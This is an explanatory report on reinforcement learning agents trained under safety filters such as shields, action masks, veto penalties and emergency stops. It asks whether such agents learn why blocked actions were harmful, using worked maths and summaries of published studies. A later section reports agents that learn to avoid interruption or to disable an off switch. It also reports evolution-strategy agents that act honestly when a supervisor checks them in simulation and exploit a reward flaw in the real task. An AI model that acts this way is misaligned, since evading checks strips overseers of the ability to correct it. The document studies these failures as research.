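# Do agents that are blocked from catastrophes learn why those actions were bad?

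## How agents are blocked, and what learning the reason would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards whatever scores well. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go at the highest level, and engineers apply it to driving, manufacturing and healthcare. The program usually has to take a bad action to learn that it is bad. Where one mistake could kill somebody or wreck the machine, engineers can add a filter, meaning anything that checks a proposed action and can stop it. The filter keeps training safe, but the program then never observes the harm, and it is unclear what, if anything, it has learned about why the action was bad.

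### Learning by trial and error

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities of choosing each action. For example, a policy might be to turn left nine times in ten at a particular junction.

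The agent's target is reward over the long run. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes the quantity to maximise, the return, as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount rate) a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of −100 that arrives on the third step counts as −81 now. The action value of a given action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action there and follows its policy from then on. Many algorithms work by estimating action values and then favouring the actions that have high ones.

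Those estimates come from experience. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. It gets a reward of +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Searching on a low battery sometimes yields cans and sometimes ends in a rescue. When outcomes are random like this, the agent must try each action many times before its estimate is reliable, according to the opening chapter, *Introduction*. So the robot will run flat more than once while it learns, which is acceptable because the penalty is only −3 each time.

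Trial and error is acceptable when the worst result is a flat battery, but not when a car could hit a pedestrian. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) distinguish merely poor actions, such as driving too slowly, from actions that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. This report similarly uses "catastrophe" to mean an outcome so bad that the overseer wants it never to happen, even once during training. Saunders and colleagues argue that a model-free agent, which cannot predict the results of its actions, avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. A larger punishment does not solve this problem, because the agent has to incur the punishment before it can learn from it.

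Some agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe after an action. Such an agent can consider a step before taking it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a general scheme in which observations, actions and rewards are stored, and the policy, the value estimates and the optional world model can all learn from the stored data. If a filter stops every fall, that data contains no falls, so the agent has to predict what falling would be like from records of other events, unless it has knowledge from elsewhere.

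### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a person. In a scheme that Saunders and colleagues tried on Atari games, a human overseer watches the state and the agent's proposed action at every step and stops, or vetoes, any action that would be catastrophic. The overseer has to recognise a catastrophic action in time, but doesn't need a theory of what makes it catastrophic. However, the environment has to run slowly enough for a person to react, and no person can watch an agent for 100 million steps.

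A blocker, which is a filter learned from examples, therefore replaces the human. While the human supervises, the system stores each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the human vetoed it. A classifier trains on these labels until it can take over. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler version for small environments, which only needs a table of vetoed state-action pairs. Once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action once, the table is complete and the human can stop supervising. In a large environment the table is never complete, so the classifier must generalise to situations that the human never judged. Its labels show whether the human objected, but not why, so a blocker can learn the wrong feature just as an agent can.

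A shield is a filter computed from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could then overflow before the valve can be closed again.

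Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to find that last point. The procedure first marks the states that break the safety rule. It then marks every state from which the environment could push the agent into a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield permits only actions that are sure to keep the agent in unmarked states. A probabilistic variant tolerates a small risk of breaking the rule within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee depends on the model of the environment, so the shield may not protect the agent from a hazard that the model leaves out.

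An action mask acts earlier than the other methods, removing forbidden actions before the agent picks one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this for a finite set of actions, by setting the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to one. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask removes the first, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. A shield can supply the list of forbidden actions, so the same safety rule can work as a mask or as a check on proposals. The choice affects what the agent can learn, because under a mask it never proposes a forbidden action and so has no veto to learn from.

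### What follows a veto

When a filter blocks a proposed action, the agent still needs a next state and a reward. Designers provide these in three main ways, which they often combine.

Some systems block an action and let the agent choose again. Abel and colleagues describe a grid with lava pits that carry a reward of −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the action, and the agent stays in its square, receives a reward of −200 or lower, and chooses again. The agent isn't told that its action was blocked, so it can't distinguish the human's veto from a wall that gives the same penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a faster variant in which the agent submits a ranking of actions and the shield allows the highest-ranked safe one.

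Alternatively the system carries out a replacement action, a safe action in place of the vetoed one. It may be a random choice among the safe actions, a standing fallback such as braking, or the safe action closest to the proposal. This raises a question of bookkeeping. Suppose the agent proposed "forward", the system braked, and a reward arrived. Which action earned it? Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record the event:

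- credit the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned;
- do the same, but subtract a penalty;
- credit the replacement and leave the proposal out;
- store both the penalised proposal and the replacement.

The choice determines what the agent has to learn from. Alshiekh and colleagues write that under the first option "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", because the shield replaces each one with a safe action.

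The third device, a veto penalty, is a negative reward for proposing a vetoed action. It can accompany either of the other two: Saunders and colleagues combined it with replacement, and Abel and colleagues used it with a fresh choice. The penalty gives the agent an incentive to stop proposing the action without anyone being harmed. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so they keep the shield on after training.

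If the filter is permanent and its model is right, it may not matter whether the agent has learned anything about danger. Könighofer and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the reward can be simpler when the agent need not learn what the shield enforces. They also list a drawback: exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. What the agent has learned matters once somebody removes the filter, or the agent meets a hazard the filter was not built for.

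### A robot at a stairwell

For example, a warehouse robot might earn a reward for each parcel it delivers and lose a little for every second it spends. The shortest route between two sets of shelves crosses the north-east corner of the floor, where yellow tape marks the edge of an open stairwell one storey deep. Whenever the robot tries to roll over the edge, a filter blocks the move, and the robot brakes and receives a penalty. After enough blocked moves, it starts to turn away before it reaches the edge.

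The robot may have learned to avoid drops, yellow tape, or this corner. Every veto fits all three rules, because the drop, the tape and the corner have always appeared together. The three rules also produce the same driving on the training floor, so watching the robot there will not show which one it learned.

Elsewhere, these rules soon lead to different behavior. A robot that avoids yellow tape will roll off an unmarked loading dock and take pointless detours around tape on flat ground. A robot that avoids the corner is safe only there, and it will keep avoiding that corner after builders have floored over the stairwell. Only the rule about drops works in all these cases, provided the robot's sensors can detect depth.

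### Four standards for learning why

The claim "the robot knows why it was stopped" is too vague to test. Four clearer standards can replace it, each stricter than the last.

1. With the filter off, the robot no longer proposes the vetoed action. This is the switch-off test: run the trained agent without its filter and see what it proposes and does by itself. A robot that has left all the caution to the filter fails. Robots that follow any of the three rules pass.
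2. The robot passes a new-layout test, which presents a known kind of hazard in a place or arrangement that it has not met. A stairwell in the middle of another floor catches the robot that learned "avoid this corner". If the new stairwell has tape round it, the robot that learned "avoid yellow tape" still passes, so a careful tester leaves the tape off.
3. The robot passes a new-hazard test. Here the hazard looks or works differently but is bad for the same reason. An open lift shaft would serve, or a conveyor belt that ends in mid-air.
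4. The robot can predict what would have happened. Had the move at the stairwell gone ahead, it would have fallen one storey; had there been a closed gate across the edge, it would have bumped into the gate. The prediction can be a sentence, or it can be the output of a world model. A tester can check it in a simulator, or by pushing a dead weight over the edge.

A robot that never moves avoids every hazard, so tests of the second and third standards need both real hazards and harmless lookalikes, such as tape on a flat floor or a dark mat that resembles a hole. A robot could also predict its fall accurately and still roll forward if nothing in its reward counted against falling. Meeting the fourth standard is therefore meaningful only if the robot also meets the other three.

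All four concern what the agent does and what it predicts, so a robot could meet all of them whether or not it consciously understands or experiences anything.

### What each kind of experience shows the agent

A veto is one of several ways an agent can find out about a danger. Training in a simulator is a common alternative. In the version that Abel and colleagues formalise, the agent practises in the simulator while a human watches, and it moves to the real task when the human judges it ready. An agent with a world model can also learn from imagined rollouts, which are sequences of future steps that the model generates but nobody carries out. If the agent can understand an explanation, somebody can also just tell it the reason. At the stairwell, the possibilities look like this:

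| Kind of experience | What reaches the robot | Where the information about harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Its move does not go through; it stays put or brakes | There is none |
| Veto with penalty | The same, plus a negative reward | A number that the designer chose |
| Real catastrophe | The fall, as far as its sensors survive to record it, and the reward that follows | The environment |
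| Simulated catastrophe | A fall inside the simulator | What the simulator's builders knew about falling |
| Imagined rollout | Predicted observations, which may or may not include a fall | Whatever data trained the world model |
| Stated reason | A description, such as "the floor ends here and you would fall" | The person or program that gives the reason |

Even a robot that really falls learns only what the harm is. It still has to work out which feature of the place caused the fall, because the fall happened at yellow tape and in the north-east corner. In a simulator, the builder can remove the tape and run the fall again.

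## Mathematical analysis: what a vetoed action changes in the agent

An agent stores what it has learned as numbers, and each training step changes some of them. One way to find out what an agent learns from a veto is to follow a single veto through the update and see which numbers change. The result depends on seemingly minor design choices, such as whether the filter acts before or after the agent picks an action, and which action the system records afterwards.

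### One action under a mask and under a penalty

Many agents give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total. Equal scores give equal probabilities. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy directly. The agent draws an action, receives a return G, and the algorithm changes the score of each action in proportion to

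- G × (1 − p) for the action the agent took,
- G × (0 − p) for every other action,

where p is that action's current probability. A positive return raises the chosen action and lowers the rest, and a negative return does the reverse.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions. Each action has a score of 1, which gives it a probability of 0.25, and earns a reward of +1. If the agent takes the first action, the update to the scores is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. If the rules forbid the third action, an action mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. Its probability drops to practically zero and the others rise to one third each. If the agent again takes the first action, the update is about [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The third entry is zero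 because the mask replaced the score with a constant, so changing the original score cannot affect what the agent does.

Huang and Ontañón prove that this update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Masking therefore doesn't distort what the agent learns about the permitted actions, but the agent learns nothing about the forbidden one. Adding the full update to the scores changes them to 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If the mask is then removed, the forbidden action has a probability of 0.23, the second highest of the four, because training lowered the scores of two harmless actions below its own. (Real step sizes are much smaller, but the direction is the same.) In a neural network the scores share earlier layers, so the masked score can also change as those layers change, for reasons unrelated to danger.

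With a veto penalty, the system returns a reward of −1 when the agent proposes the third action and the filter stops it. The formula gives −1 × [−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25], which is [0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25]. Applied in full, this update cuts the third action's probability from 0.25 to 0.11, so the agent learns to propose that action less often in that state. But the consequences enter the formula only through G, so if a stairwell, a wall and a faulty sensor each produce a −1 in the same state, they produce the same update.

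The push against the vetoed action also weakens as the action becomes less likely. Averaged over the agent's choices, the push on an action's score equals the action's probability times its advantage, which is how far its return lies above or below the agent's average. If permitted actions earn +1 and the vetoed one earns −1, the average push on the vetoed action is −0.375 when its probability is 0.25, but only about −0.02 when its probability is 0.01. By then the agent rarely proposes the action, so it rarely receives the penalty. The probability keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so an agent that samples its actions from the softmax will still propose the catastrophe now and then.

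A larger penalty teaches agents to avoid forbidden actions faster, but it can also keep them from learning the task. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, where the forbidden actions were illegal moves such as giving orders to an empty square. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of −1 stopped selecting invalid units altogether but harvested nothing, while agents with a penalty of −0.01 had an average return of 40. On the three larger maps, no penalty they tried brought the average return above 1, while masked agents reached 40 on every map. Each setting had only four runs, so the exact numbers are rough, but the gap is very large. Masking let agents learn the task but taught them nothing about the illegal moves, which penalized agents usually learned to avoid.

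They also tested a hybrid, in which the agent picks from the masked probabilities but the algorithm updates with the unmasked formula. In the four-action example, this lowers the score of the forbidden third action by 0.25 whenever another action earns +1, even though the agent has never proposed the forbidden one. Its score depends on how the permitted actions turn out, and would rise again if they went badly, because a negative G flips the sign. The hybrid learned the harvesting task, but its policy changed much more sharply between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of training to solve the task, compared with 18% for the ordinary mask.

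### Which action gets the credit

When the filter replaces the agent's action with another, what the agent learns depends on which of the two actions is recorded. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes "forward" at the stairwell and the filter turns it left instead. The robot takes the long way round and delivers its parcel, for a return of 10. The values of "forward" and "left" both start at 0, and each update moves the recorded action's value halfway to the return that followed.

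If the system credits the proposal, the value of "forward" climbs to 5, then 7.5, and towards 10. The robot has learned that proposing to drive into a stairwell leads to delivered parcels, which is true as long as the filter is there. If the system credits the executed action, "left" climbs towards 10 and "forward" stays at 0. The robot will then prefer "left" and would pass a switch-off test at this spot, but only because the starting value of "forward" is lower than the value it learned for "left". Designers sometimes start all values high to encourage exploration. If the values had started at 20, "forward" would have stayed at 20 and the robot would propose it on every visit.

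Which action to credit depends partly on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn from actions that their current policy chose, which favours crediting the proposal, as Krasowski and colleagues explain in their survey. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that something else chose, so they can credit the replacement. Of the 13 general-purpose systems in the survey that replace unsafe actions, six penalise the proposal, five credit it without a penalty, and two credit the replacement. In the survey's experiments, on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty improved training.

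Crediting the proposed action causes a further problem for an agent with a world model. In the lava grid of Abel and colleagues, a blocked agent stays put and receives a penalty. A world model trained on records from that grid would predict that stepping into lava leaves the agent where it was. The agent would avoid the lava but still fail the fourth standard, which is to predict the harm correctly.

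Some filters use action projection, which replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action. Many unsafe proposals can then become the same safe action, a problem called action aliasing. For example, "drive one metre past the edge" and "drive ten metres past the edge" both become "stop at the edge", with the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot tell which proposal was worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes one remedy, in which a task critic (a network that estimates action values) learns from the executed action and a separate penalty critic learns from the unsafe proposal. The weight on the penalty still needs tuning. The quadrotor needed a high weight before interventions fell, while a low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal.

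Designers can also make the penalty grow with the distance between the proposal and its replacement, so that a ten-metre correction is penalised more than a one-metre correction. But this distance may not match the harm the proposed action would have caused. For example, the agent would receive a smaller penalty for a proposal slightly over the edge of a ten-storey drop than for one far over the edge of a kerb.

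### Agents that ignore the filter and agents that plan around it

So far the filter has acted on one step at a time. An agent that plans ahead can also learn where interventions happen and change its route because of them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), treated this as a fault to remove. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the designers wanted it to fetch boxes. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again.

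"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. It proves that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best available action will follow, is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa, which uses the action that actually follows, is not safely interruptible, but a small modification makes it so.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises this to almost any filter. An ordinary decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount rate and the probabilities of moving from state to state. The paper's modified-action decision process adds the probability that a given action is carried out, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The policy the agent has learned can therefore differ from the one an observer sees. The probability depends on the whole policy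 because some overseers inspect more than the current proposal. They might, for example, run the agent in a simulator before deciding.

Algorithms that agree in an ordinary decision process come apart here, depending on what they optimise. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the highest Q(s′, a′) in the next state s′).

This equation has no term for the filter, so its solution is the best policy for a world without one. Sarsa uses the value of a particular next action instead of the highest value. If the algorithm draws that action from the agent's own policy ("virtual Sarsa"), the equation again has no term for the filter. If it uses the action the system carried out ("empirical Sarsa"), the agent accounts for future interventions but not for a possible intervention on its current action. Empirical Sarsa doesn't always have a solution. Evolution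 strategies maximise the total reward received with the filter in place, by trying many variants of a policy and keeping what scores well.

An agent can avoid the filter in two ways. It can steer towards states where the filter interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can adjust its policy so that the overseer sees nothing to stop. An agent that maximises total reward has an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa creates an incentive only for the first, and the other two algorithms create no incentive for either.

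Langlois and Everitt built a small test of this in which the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. In the real task, honest completion earns 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3; in the simulation, the same behaviors earn 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces an abort, which gives a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended the same way.

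| Algorithm | Response to the filter | Learned behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores it | Picks the real task, tries to exploit, gets stopped | Close to −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores it | The same | Close to −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later interventions | Picks the simulation and exploits it | Close to 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Adapts fully, including by evasion | Completes honestly in simulation, exploits in reality | Highest of the four |

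None of the four agents learned to do the real task honestly. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the worst scores may be the most useful because their flaw is easy to see. But ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In a second environment, the agent could drink whisky, which made most of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because their equations leave out self-inflicted damage as well as a supervisor's interference.

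### What the proofs assume about trying every action

An agent that ignores the filter would value "forward" at the stairwell by what happens when the robot actually goes forward, so it would stay back with the filter off. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to these values if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Under a hard veto, one that never lets the action through, the agent never executes "forward" at the edge. The theorem then no longer applies, and the value of "forward" there stays where it started. Random exploration doesn't help, because the filter also blocks random proposals.

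The supervisor in the paper's experiment was less strict. According to the paper's appendix, the Q-learning agent picked a random action 10% of the time, and the supervisor judged the policy with this randomness included. Once the agent had settled on exploiting, about 7% of the supervisor's checks would therefore have found some other action and let the real one go ahead, which allowed the agent to learn the reward for exploiting.

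Orseau and Armstrong deliberately let some interruptions fail, because interrupting with certainty can prevent convergence. The probability of failure shrinks as training goes on. In one schedule, on the *n*th visit to a state, the chance of failure and the rate of random exploration are both proportional to 1/√n. Their product is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent carries out every action infinitely often. A failed interruption is a nuisance for a robot in the rain, but at the stairwell it means a fall. With four possible actions and both constants set to 1, the formula implies an average of at least 2.4 falls in the first 10,000 visits to the edge. Smaller constants make the falls rarer, but the total still grows without limit, so a proof that relies on this schedule cannot cover a hazard where even one fall is too many.

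Recording the proposed action instead of the executed one partly solves the problem. The agent can propose "forward" any number of times, so the condition holds again. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the action before modification makes the intervention part of the environment, so Q-learning takes it into account. (This requires the filter's decision to depend only on the state and the proposed action, not on the rest of the policy.) But the values now converge to those of a world that always contains the filter. In the parcel example, the value of "forward" converges to 10, or to 10 minus the penalty, and doesn't reflect the fall.

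An untested value can also distort the values of other states. Suppose the robot loses 1 each second, has not yet delivered a parcel, and starts with all values at 0, and the system credits executed actions. The value of every action it executes falls below 0, while the value of "forward" at the edge stays at 0. Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state, so the edge starts to look like the best place on the floor, and the robot goes there and repeatedly proposes "forward". Krasowski and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning for masked agents that uses the highest value among the permitted actions only. This stops the untested value from drawing the robot to the edge, but no later calculation then uses the vetoed action's value, whether or not that value is correct.

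The theorems cover agents that keep a separate table entry for each state and action. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, in a three-action environment. It behaved unlike the other algorithms, and they left a precise account of its behavior to future work. Their results therefore can't simply be combined with Huang and Ontañón's policy-gradient calculations.

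### How a penalty spreads to places the agent has not seen

In a neural network, states share parameters, so an update made in one state also changes the action scores in others, which doesn't happen when each state has its own table entry. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a harmful case, in which an action is useless or unsafe in every state the agent has visited but necessary in one it has not yet reached.

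Suppose the warehouse robot has an action "release", which drops its parcel. In the aisles, a filter vetoes this action and gives the robot a penalty, because the parcel could hit somebody. At the delivery chute, "release" is the right action. Two features describe each place: whether the robot is in an aisle, and whether it is carrying a parcel. An aisle is therefore (1, 1) and the chute is (0, 1). The score of "release" is a weighted sum of these features. Each penalty in the aisle lowers both weights by, say, 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.2 in the aisle and by 0.1 at the chute. Thirty such updates lower the score at the chute by 3 before the robot has ever been there.

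The theorem in Zabounidis and colleagues turns this into a bound. If all *n* actions start out equally likely, the probability of the suppressed action at the unvisited state is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where K is the total drop in its score there. For the robot, with four actions and K = 3, that is about 0.012, down from 0.25. The bound needs two conditions. The action must be worse than some valid alternative at every visited state, and the features of the unvisited state must overlap with those of the visited states, weighted by how strongly each pushed the action down. The proof also treats the features as fixed, whereas a real network changes them during training. And although the paper describes the suppression as exponential in training steps, the formula makes it exponential in K. K grows more and more slowly as the agent stops proposing the action, for the same reason that a veto penalty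 fades.

The measured effect was still large. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a ladder leading down. The agent's probability of choosing it where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. Invalid actions in Craftax do nothing and earn 0, so the probability fell because of wasted turns, without any penalty. The agents did recover. The strongest unmasked architecture reached a return of 43.9, against 45.6 with a mask, so the main harm was slower training. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, is meant to keep the probability above a minimum. With rewards of at most 1 and the bonus and discount rate that Huang and Ontañón used, the minimum in the theorem is e^(−10,000), which is practically zero.

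Zabounidis and colleagues count unsafe actions, such as walking into lava, as invalid, but the actions they tracked were harmless ones like opening doors. Applying their result to vetoed catastrophes is therefore an inference, though the algebra is the same. The effect can also help the agent. Vetoes at one stairwell lower the score of "forward" at a stairwell the robot has never seen, if the network's features make the two alike. The score also falls at other drops if the features encode depth, but if they encode yellow tape, it falls near tape even on flat ground.

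Training with a mask puts little pressure on the network to form such features. Zabounidis and colleagues compared its internal activations in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. In masked agents, the correlation between the two stayed between about 0.8 and 1, which fits their finding that these agents fail when the mask is removed. They then trained the same network to predict whether the mask would allow each action. The correlation fell to about 0.4, and the predictions were 99% accurate. Hand-written rules supplied the training labels, a yes or no for each action, so the network learned where the mask applies without being given a reason.

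## Mathematical analysis: how much a record of vetoes reveals about the reason

Suppose an agent had none of these learning problems, so it remembered every veto, attributed each one to the right action and drew every conclusion that followed. It could still learn only what the vetoes reveal, which may not be enough to identify the filter's rule or to tell which of the many permitted ways of behaving are good.

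### Rules that fit every veto at the stairwell

Three yes-or-no features can describe each place in the warehouse: whether there is a drop, whether there is yellow tape, and whether it is in the north-east corner. A rule for the filter assigns "veto" or "allow" to each of the eight possible combinations of features, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The training floor contains only two of these combinations: the stairwell, which has all three features, and the open floor, which has none. The filter vetoes moves into the stairwell and allows moves on the open floor, which eliminates three quarters of the rules and leaves 64.

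Of those 64 rules, 32 veto an unmarked drop elsewhere in the building and 32 allow it. A thousand more vetoes at the same stairwell would not eliminate a single one. A label for a new combination halves the number, so six labels, one for each missing combination, would settle the rule. The 64 include the three rules that the robot might have learned, which give these verdicts:

| Place | "Avoid drops" | "Avoid yellow tape" | "Avoid this corner" |
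|---|---|---|---|
| The original stairwell | Veto | Veto | Veto |
| An unmarked loading dock elsewhere | Veto | Allow | Allow |
| Tape on flat ground elsewhere | Allow | Veto | Allow |
| The corner, floored over and without tape | Allow | Allow | Veto |

If these are the only candidates, one veto at the loading dock rules out all of them except "avoid drops". Two permissions, one at the flat tape and one at the floored-over corner, together do the same. A system that stores vetoes but discards permissions therefore loses useful evidence.

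*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) formalises this kind of reasoning with a cleaning robot that must not roll down a staircase. The version space is the set of rules that fit all the labels so far, and the region of disagreement is the set of states where two of those rules disagree. An agent pursuing its task collects labels only along its route, so it is hard to guarantee how fast the region shrinks. Once the warehouse robot keeps away from the stairwell, it triggers no more vetoes.

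Knowing exactly where the filter steps in would still not settle why. Any one of three reasons could justify a veto at every drop in the building: the fall might wreck the robot, break the parcel, or hurt somebody below. A deep puddle is different, because it could ruin the robot's electronics without harming a sealed parcel or the staff. To separate the reasons, the record would need to include hazards that cause one of these harms without the others.

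### Many policies avoid every veto

An agent that knows exactly which actions the filter would veto may still not know what to do instead. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses this problem for a supervisor who watches a robot and presses a stop button when something goes wrong. The button ends the run just after the action, whereas a veto comes just before it, but mathematically both amount to a penalty on a state-action pair.

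The analysis describes a policy by its visitation distribution, which is the share of the agent's time that goes to each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the factor (1 − γ) makes all the shares add up to 1. If γ is 0.9 and the robot always chooses "forward" at the edge at step 2 but never at any other step, the pair (edge, forward) has a share of 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081.

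Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes on the pair (s, a). The intervention rate is the sum of φ(s, a) × d(s, a) over all pairs. This sum is linear in the visitation distribution d, so doubling the time spent on a vetoed pair doubles its contribution. The agent's long-run reward is the same sum with the reward for each pair in place of φ(s, a), so it is also linear in d.

The visitation distributions that an agent can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided shape, usually in many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum on a face, which may be a single corner, an edge or a whole side. The policies with the fewest interventions therefore make up a face of the polytope. An agent trained only to avoid interventions will end up somewhere on that face, but its objective doesn't determine where.

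For example, suppose the warehouse robot makes one choice per run: take the detour (reward 10), stand still (reward 0) or roll over the edge (vetoed). The possible mixtures of these choices form a triangle with one choice at each corner. The intervention rate is the share of runs in which the robot chooses to roll over the edge. This rate is zero all along the side between detour and standing still, while the reward falls from 10 to 0. If the filter also vetoed standing still, the rate would be zero only at the detour corner.

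Pronovost and colleagues treat a filter as more informative when the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies on this face is smaller. In the example, the gap is 10 for the filter that vetoes only the edge and 0 for the one that also vetoes standing still. If the gap is at most ε, every policy with the fewest interventions comes within ε of the best one on the face. If the face has more than one point, no method of picking a point finds the best one for every task. To prove this, they take the point the method picks, find a state-action pair on which another point differs, and construct a reward that depends only on that pair and favours the other point.

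At one extreme, a filter vetoes every departure from the best policy, so the face is a single point, the gap is zero, and avoiding vetoes is the same as doing the task. At the other extreme, a filter vetoes one bad action in one state. The face then contains every policy that never takes that action there, including useless ones, and the gap can be as wide as with no filter. A filter against catastrophes is usually close to this uninformative extreme by design, because it allows actions that are merely poor.

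But a gap of zero doesn't mean that the agent knows why the vetoed actions were bad. A filter that vetoes every departure from the best policy stops the robot at the stairwell, but also when it chooses a route that takes two seconds too long. The two vetoes look alike, so the robot would end up behaving perfectly on this floor without being able to tell which of the vetoed actions were catastrophes. The polytope also belongs to one environment, so a zero gap on the training floor doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid an unmarked drop on another floor.

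### A lander that stays in the air

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, train agents on interventions alone. The step that leads to an intervention earns −1, every other step earns 0, and there is no reward for the task. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the need to brake shows that something had already gone wrong, even though the braking isn't an example of good driving. RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best variants of DAgger, a method that copies the supervisor's corrections. It relies on one assumption, that supervisors tend to intervene when the agent's behavior is bad for the task, which in terms of the polytope means that the filter has to be informative.

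Pronovost and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't. Their own method, RIFT, starts from a prior policy, which is an existing and imperfect policy for the same task. It might come from copying demonstrations or from training in a simulator. The agent then maximises

−(interventions) − ω × (divergence from the prior policy),

where the divergence measures how far its action probabilities have moved from the prior's, and ω sets how much that matters. With ω at 0, the objective is that of RLIF.

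The main test was Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a craft has to touch down on a landing pad. In one set of runs, the filter reacted only to the craft's rate of descent and its closeness to the ground. Both kinds of agent learned to avoid vetoes, but the RLIF agents did so by staying away from the ground, and their behavior varied a lot between training runs, while the RIFT agents landed. Staying away from the ground and descending slowly would both avoid every veto for descending too fast, and only the prior policy favored descending slowly.

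A theorem in the paper shows that as ω shrinks towards zero, avoiding interventions takes absolute priority, and the prior determines which of the remaining policies the agent follows. The agent behaves as if its reward for each permitted action were the logarithm of that action's probability under the prior, plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Suppose that near the ground the prior gives "descend fast" a probability of 0.69, "descend slowly" 0.30 and "hover" 0.01. The filter rules out the fast descent. The slow descent receives log 0.30 = −1.2 and hovering receives log 0.01 = −4.6, whereas both would receive 0 under RLIF, so here the agent has a reason to come down.

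The prior has to contain information that the interventions lack. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training a prior from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It succeeded in almost half its runs, and RIFT barely changed that rate. A prior that gives every action the same probability doesn't help either, and reduces RIFT to RLIF.

They also varied the strength of the filter. Here a simulated supervisor compared the agent's action with the best one and stopped the run if the expected loss of return exceeded a threshold, which they set at 5, 3 or 1. A lower threshold makes the filter more informative. RIFT consistently did better than RLIF, and by most when the filter was lenient and the prior was good. Further tests made the stops late or unreliable, with these success rates once training was over and the supervisor was gone:

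| Change to the filter | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (two sets of runs) | 62% and 66% | 99% |
| Stops come 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops come 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the actions it should stop | 31% | 99% |
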